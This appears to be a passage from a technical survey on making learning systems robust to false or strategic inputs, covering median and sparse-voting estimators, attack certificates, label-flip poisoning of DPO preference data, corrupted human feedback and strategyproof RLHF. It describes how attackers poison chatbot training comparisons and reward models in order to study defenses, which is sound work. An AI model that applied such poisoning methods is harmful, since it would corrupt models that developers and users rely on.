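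The median is the simplest estimate of this kind. Suppose honest signals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a tenth of all signals are false and equal to −1,000. The average falls from 0.5 to about −100, while the median falls only to 0.44. But the median can be a poor estimate even without an attack. If a viewer finishes 30% of the cooking videos she is offered, and the learner records 1 for finishing and 0 for skipping, the median is 0.

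Neither the average nor the median helps when there are very few ratings. If nobody has rated a film, one false rating determines its score under both. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore require that removing any one voter change no score by more than a fixed amount L. F malicious voters can then move a score by at most F × L. One of their methods picks the score z that minimizes

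z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is the rating from voter n. The first term pulls the score toward 0, and each voter pulls it toward their own rating with a strength of at most 1. With L = 0.1, voters who all give a rating of 1 raise the score by 0.1 each until ten of them bring it to 1. A lone attacker can move an unrated film no further than 0.1 in either direction, but three honest admirers can't lift it above 0.3. Allouah and colleagues also built an estimate that keeps the same cap and equals the plain average once enough people have voted. With ratings between −1 and 1 and L = 0.1, 80 voters are enough, so the cap costs nothing for popular films.

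### Pulling the state back, or hiding it

Regularization adds a constant pull toward some reference value r. For the one-number learner with a pull of strength σ, the update becomes

x′ = x + h(z − x) + hσ(r − x)

and the long-run average estimate is (average signal + σr)/(1 + σ). Take the viewer who mildly likes cooking videos, whose honest signals average 0.5, and an attacker with a tenth of the signals. Without regularization, the attacker can lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.35. With σ = 1 and r = 0, the attack lowers it from 0.25 to 0.175. The damage is half as large, but so is the honest estimate, and the attacker still needs only a third of the signals to make the learner neutral.

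A reference value of 0.5 works better here, since the attack then lowers the estimate only to 0.425. But if the viewer stops liking cooking videos and her signals come to average −0.5, the estimate settles at 0 and never reaches her new taste. When developers train chatbots, a penalty for moving away from a reference model has the same limitation, because it preserves the reference model's errors along with what it got right.

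Hiding the learner's state from attackers doesn't protect the one-number learner, but it can make a big difference when an attack depends on timing, like the one that used fake film records to take over a bandit learner. Still, designers can't rely on secrecy, because attackers can often infer the state from a model's outputs.

### A bound against every adaptive attacker

Bose and colleagues' certificate assumes that the attacker sees everything. They treat the attack as a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning when actions have partly random results. At each step the attacker chooses a false item z, which reaches the learner with probability ε, and the learner then updates its state from θ to θ′. The attacker receives a reward ℓ(θ) at each step, such as the learner's prediction error, and tries to maximize its long-run average.

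Finding the best attack means searching through every possible policy, but a bound on all of them takes much less work. Choose any function λ of the state and compute

C = the largest value of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all states θ and allowed inputs z, where E is the average over what the learner might receive. No attacker's long-run average can exceed C. This is because the payoff at each step is at most C + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ′)]. When we add up many steps, each λ cancels against the one before it and only the first and last remain. If λ is bounded, their contribution per step vanishes as the run gets longer.

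For the one-number learner, let the attacker's payoff be −x, so that it wants the estimate as low as possible, and take λ(x) = −x/h. With ε = 0.1 and honest signals averaging 0.5, the expression is

−x − [(1−h)x + h(0.45 + 0.1z)]/h + x/h = −0.45 − 0.1z

The estimate x cancels, and the remaining expression is largest at z = −1, where it equals −0.35. The long-run average estimate therefore can't fall below 0.35. An attacker who always sends −1 reaches this bound, so it is exact.

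A poor choice of λ still gives a true bound, but a weaker one. With h = 0.1, λ(x) = −5x guarantees only that the average stays above −0.325, and λ = 0 guarantees only −1, which we already knew. Searching for the best λ is the dual of the attacker's problem, and under technical conditions the two problems have the same optimal value.

The payoff determines what the certificate covers. With this payoff, it bounds only the average. A payoff of 1 when the estimate is below −0.5, and 0 otherwise, would instead bound the share of time the estimate spends below that value.

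A designer can also use certificates to choose a step size or a regularization strength. Bose and colleagues pick the settings that minimize

loss on honest data + κ × certificate

averaged over datasets similar to the one the learner will face. A larger κ gives up more ordinary performance for more protection.

They tested this on linear classifiers that used features from a pretrained image network, and let the attacker control 1% to 5% of the data. In one test, they chose the settings using pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then applied them to telling 1s from 7s. Three kinds of attack all did less damage than the certificates allowed, as the proof guarantees. The size of the gap is more informative, and could mean that the certificates are loose or that the attacks were weak. They also tested a linear reward model on HelpSteer, a dataset of chatbot answers with human scores for qualities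 such as helpfulness. Settings with poor certificates were also more vulnerable to actual attacks.

A third experiment is harder to interpret. Bose and colleagues report that adding random noise to each update greatly reduced the damage in a task of estimating 20 averages at once. Their formula gives no reason to expect this, because noise can only raise the bound. Because the update is linear, an attacker who ignores the noise shifts the estimate just as far on average, and the noise adds its own error.

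The certificates they could compute cover estimates of averages and linear classifiers with fixed features, including simple reward models. These certificates don't cover neural networks whose features change during training, such as those behind chatbots.

### Training on comparisons when some are false

Flipping a label shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed amount, so a developer can calculate before training how much damage each flip could do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* uses this calculation to defend against an attacker who flips up to K of N labels. The developer deletes the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage, without trying to guess which labels are false.

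After this trimming, any K flips can shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N−K), where δ is the largest effect among the remaining comparisons. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons have an effect of 2, the rest have an effect of 0.2, and K is 100. Deleting the 100 cuts the worst-case shift from 0.02 to about 0.002. But most or all of the deleted labels may have been honest, and losing them can shift the gradient by up to 0.022, according to the paper's formula. The sum of these two bounds is the guarantee a developer can calculate in advance, and it is never better than the simple worst-case bound for leaving the data alone. Trimming helps only if the deleted comparisons would have taught the model much the same as the ones that remain.

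The paper tested the method on 160,000 comparisons, of which the attacker flipped 30%. It presents this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. The table shows each policy's KL divergence from a policy that ordinary DPO learned from honest labels. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. The "extra pull" is an added penalty for moving away from the reference weights.

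| Method | Honest labels | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Extra pull | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and extra pull | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The correction for random errors was the best method against random flips and by far the worst against targeted ones. A developer who treats an attack as noise may therefore make it several times more effective. Trimming alone did worse than no defense against the targeted attack, because it deleted only 42% of the flipped comparisons. The extra pull helped against that attack, but it made the result worse by 0.069 when nobody was attacking. In smaller tests on three datasets, with 5% of labels flipped, policies trained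 with the extra pull ended farther from the honest result than policies trained with ordinary DPO.

Trimming also needs a good guess at K, because a guess that is too low invalidates the guarantee. When the developer prepared for 48,000 flips and there were none, trimming moved the policy by 0.018. The guarantees hold when the features are fixed and the attacker makes all the flips before training, even if the attacker knows the defense.

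Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, cover comparisons that arrive one at a time, with at most C false labels in T rounds. Their learner weights each comparison according to its uncertainty. It tries to do well on average in the worst fraction α of outcomes, and its regret is at most proportional to

√(T/α) + C/α

ignoring smaller terms. The first part is the cost of learning from honest but noisy people, and the second is the price of the false labels. A learner that attends only to the worst tenth of outcomes has a first term about 3.2 times larger than one that attends to all of them, and a second term ten times larger. Caution about bad outcomes makes each false label more expensive.

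Guarantees also depend on how well the data cover the policies a learner might choose. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), the best error bounds grow in proportion to the corrupted share of the data, ε, but earlier work with weaker coverage achieved only bounds that grow with √ε. If 1% of the data are corrupted, ε is 1% and √ε is 10%. Better algorithms can't remove all of this error, since *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) notes that known lower bounds on error for learners that observe rewards can be adapted to learners that see only comparisons.

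### When honest raters have a reason to exaggerate

Raters may also misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters and two features. The first rater values only feature 1 and the second only feature 2. Policy a provides 0.5 of each feature, while policy b provides 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. A developer who maximizes the raters' total value picks a, which scores 1 to b's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, the reported total for a falls to 0.5, below b's 0.75, so the developer picks b. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

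A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a classic voting theorem to prove that such rules perform very badly in general. The theorem implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. With k raters, the result can be as low as 1/k of the best achievable total, or 1% for 100 raters.

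They get around this by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the policy independently. Their method fits a separate reward model to each rater and takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose a rater's true weight is 0.8 and the median is 0.5. Reporting 1 instead of 0.8 doesn't change the median, and reporting something below 0.5 can only move it away from 0.8. Raters can still gain slightly by misreporting, because the method estimates the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The gain is at most on the order of √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The bound is also multiplied by a factor that is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly.

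However, a median can fail to reflect the preferences of a large minority. If three people give a feature a weight of 0 and two give it a weight of 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.4. Part of the bound on lost value also grows as k√(d/n), even if all the raters agree. Keeping that part constant while doubling the number of raters, k, therefore takes four times as many comparisons, n, from each.

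The rule doesn't protect against someone who registers enough accounts to control the median. Methods that rank items from many people's comparisons have a similar weakness. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) found that malicious voters can disrupt Rank Centrality, a widely used method of this kind, and proposed fast countermeasures.

### Planning around a belief that others can push

A system can also plan for the possibility that others might mislead it. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for a self-driving car that meets someone crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, who can move much faster in one direction. The car updates the probability of each type as it watches the person move.

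Most earlier safety methods treat this belief as fixed. Hu and colleagues instead plan over a joint state that includes the physical positions and the belief. For each joint state, they work out whether the car has a strategy that reaches its destination without a collision, whatever the other person does. The person might, for example, move ambiguously to keep the car uncertain and then exploit its mistake. The car can respond by steering in a way that forces the person to reveal their type.

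To keep the car from freezing, they assume that a person acts only in ways that fit some type to which the car already assigns a minimum probability, such as 20%. A type below this threshold is considered again once its probability rises above it, and the plan accounts for this. The table shows results from 1,000 trials of a simplified version that they could solve accurately. In the last column, the person could act like any type with a probability of at least 5%, which broke the assumption.

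| Car's policy | Failures | Average time | Failures, assumption broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the likeliest type | 11% | 4.5 s | 16.4% |
| Ignores unlikely types | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% |
| Guards against every type | 0% | 6.3 s | 0% |
| Plans over its belief | 0% | 4.7 s | 3.3% |

In a larger version, which they could solve only approximately and without guarantees, the new policy failed in 5.7% of trials when the adversary respected the assumption and in 36.4% when the adversary violated it. In trials where the adversary violated the assumption, the policy that guarded against every type failed only 8.1% of the time, but it failed or ran out of time in 84%.

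The joint state is the part most likely to carry over to value learning. An assistant that is 95% sure its user wants invoices sent to a new address could ask how few false inputs would have produced that belief, and what it could not undo if the belief were wrong. It could then send a draft or ask a question first, as the car turns to make a pedestrian show their type. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the method to manipulative behavior by language models.

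The guarantee would be much harder to carry over. A pedestrian can't move at a Segway's speed, but anyone with an account can send the same clicks as a genuine cooking enthusiast. A harmful change in a user profile is also often hard to define, unlike a collision. The threshold would need particular care, since an attacker could first push a true hypothesis below it. The joint plan would account for this only if it included a realistic model of how the attacker's inputs change the belief.

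### Resisting attacks and following honest changes

If the one-number learner's step size is halved from 0.1 to 0.05, an attacker needs 22 signals instead of 11 to move its estimate from 0.5 to −0.5. A viewer who has come to hate cooking videos and skips every one also sends signals of −1, so the learner takes twice as long to follow her too. The update rule uses only the signals' values, so identical signals must produce identical estimates, whether they come from the attacker or the viewer. Clipping and regularization have the same limitation. The bound on rules for updating an assistant's memory formalizes it for planted and genuine changes of mind.

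A smaller step h doesn't reduce the total error from a false signal. If −1 replaces an honest 0.5, the estimate drops by 1.5h, then recovers by a fraction h of the remaining gap at each update. Summed over all later updates, the error is 1.5 whatever h is. A smaller h makes the error smaller at first but longer-lasting, which is useful if harm occurs only when the estimate crosses some threshold.

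A learner can treat an attacker and an honest user differently only if it has information that differs between them, such as the identity of the account behind each rating. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a film once and their ratings average 0.5, and an attacker enters 200 ratings of −1 from each of ten accounts. The plain average is then −0.5, but it is 0.485 if every account counts equally. Equal weighting hardly slows honest learning, because the estimate still follows the 1,000 people almost completely if they all change their minds. The defense depends on accounts being hard to get, since an attacker with 2,000 accounts can bring the average back to −0.5.

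Corroboration can help protect a single user's profile. Suppose a genuine change of taste shows up in each channel 90% of the time, and an attacker can fake one there 20% of the time. A learner that requires two independent channels to agree accepts 81% of genuine changes, some of them with a delay, and only 4% of false ones. If one stolen password opens both channels, the second adds no protection and false changes still get through 20% of the time.

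Robust statistics can separate honest reports from false ones only when many honest sources report on the same thing and outnumber the false ones. This may hold for a popular film's quality, but it rarely holds for one person's taste, because that person is usually the only honest source. Even with many sources, a median gives the same result whether a tenth of users have honestly changed their minds or are lying.
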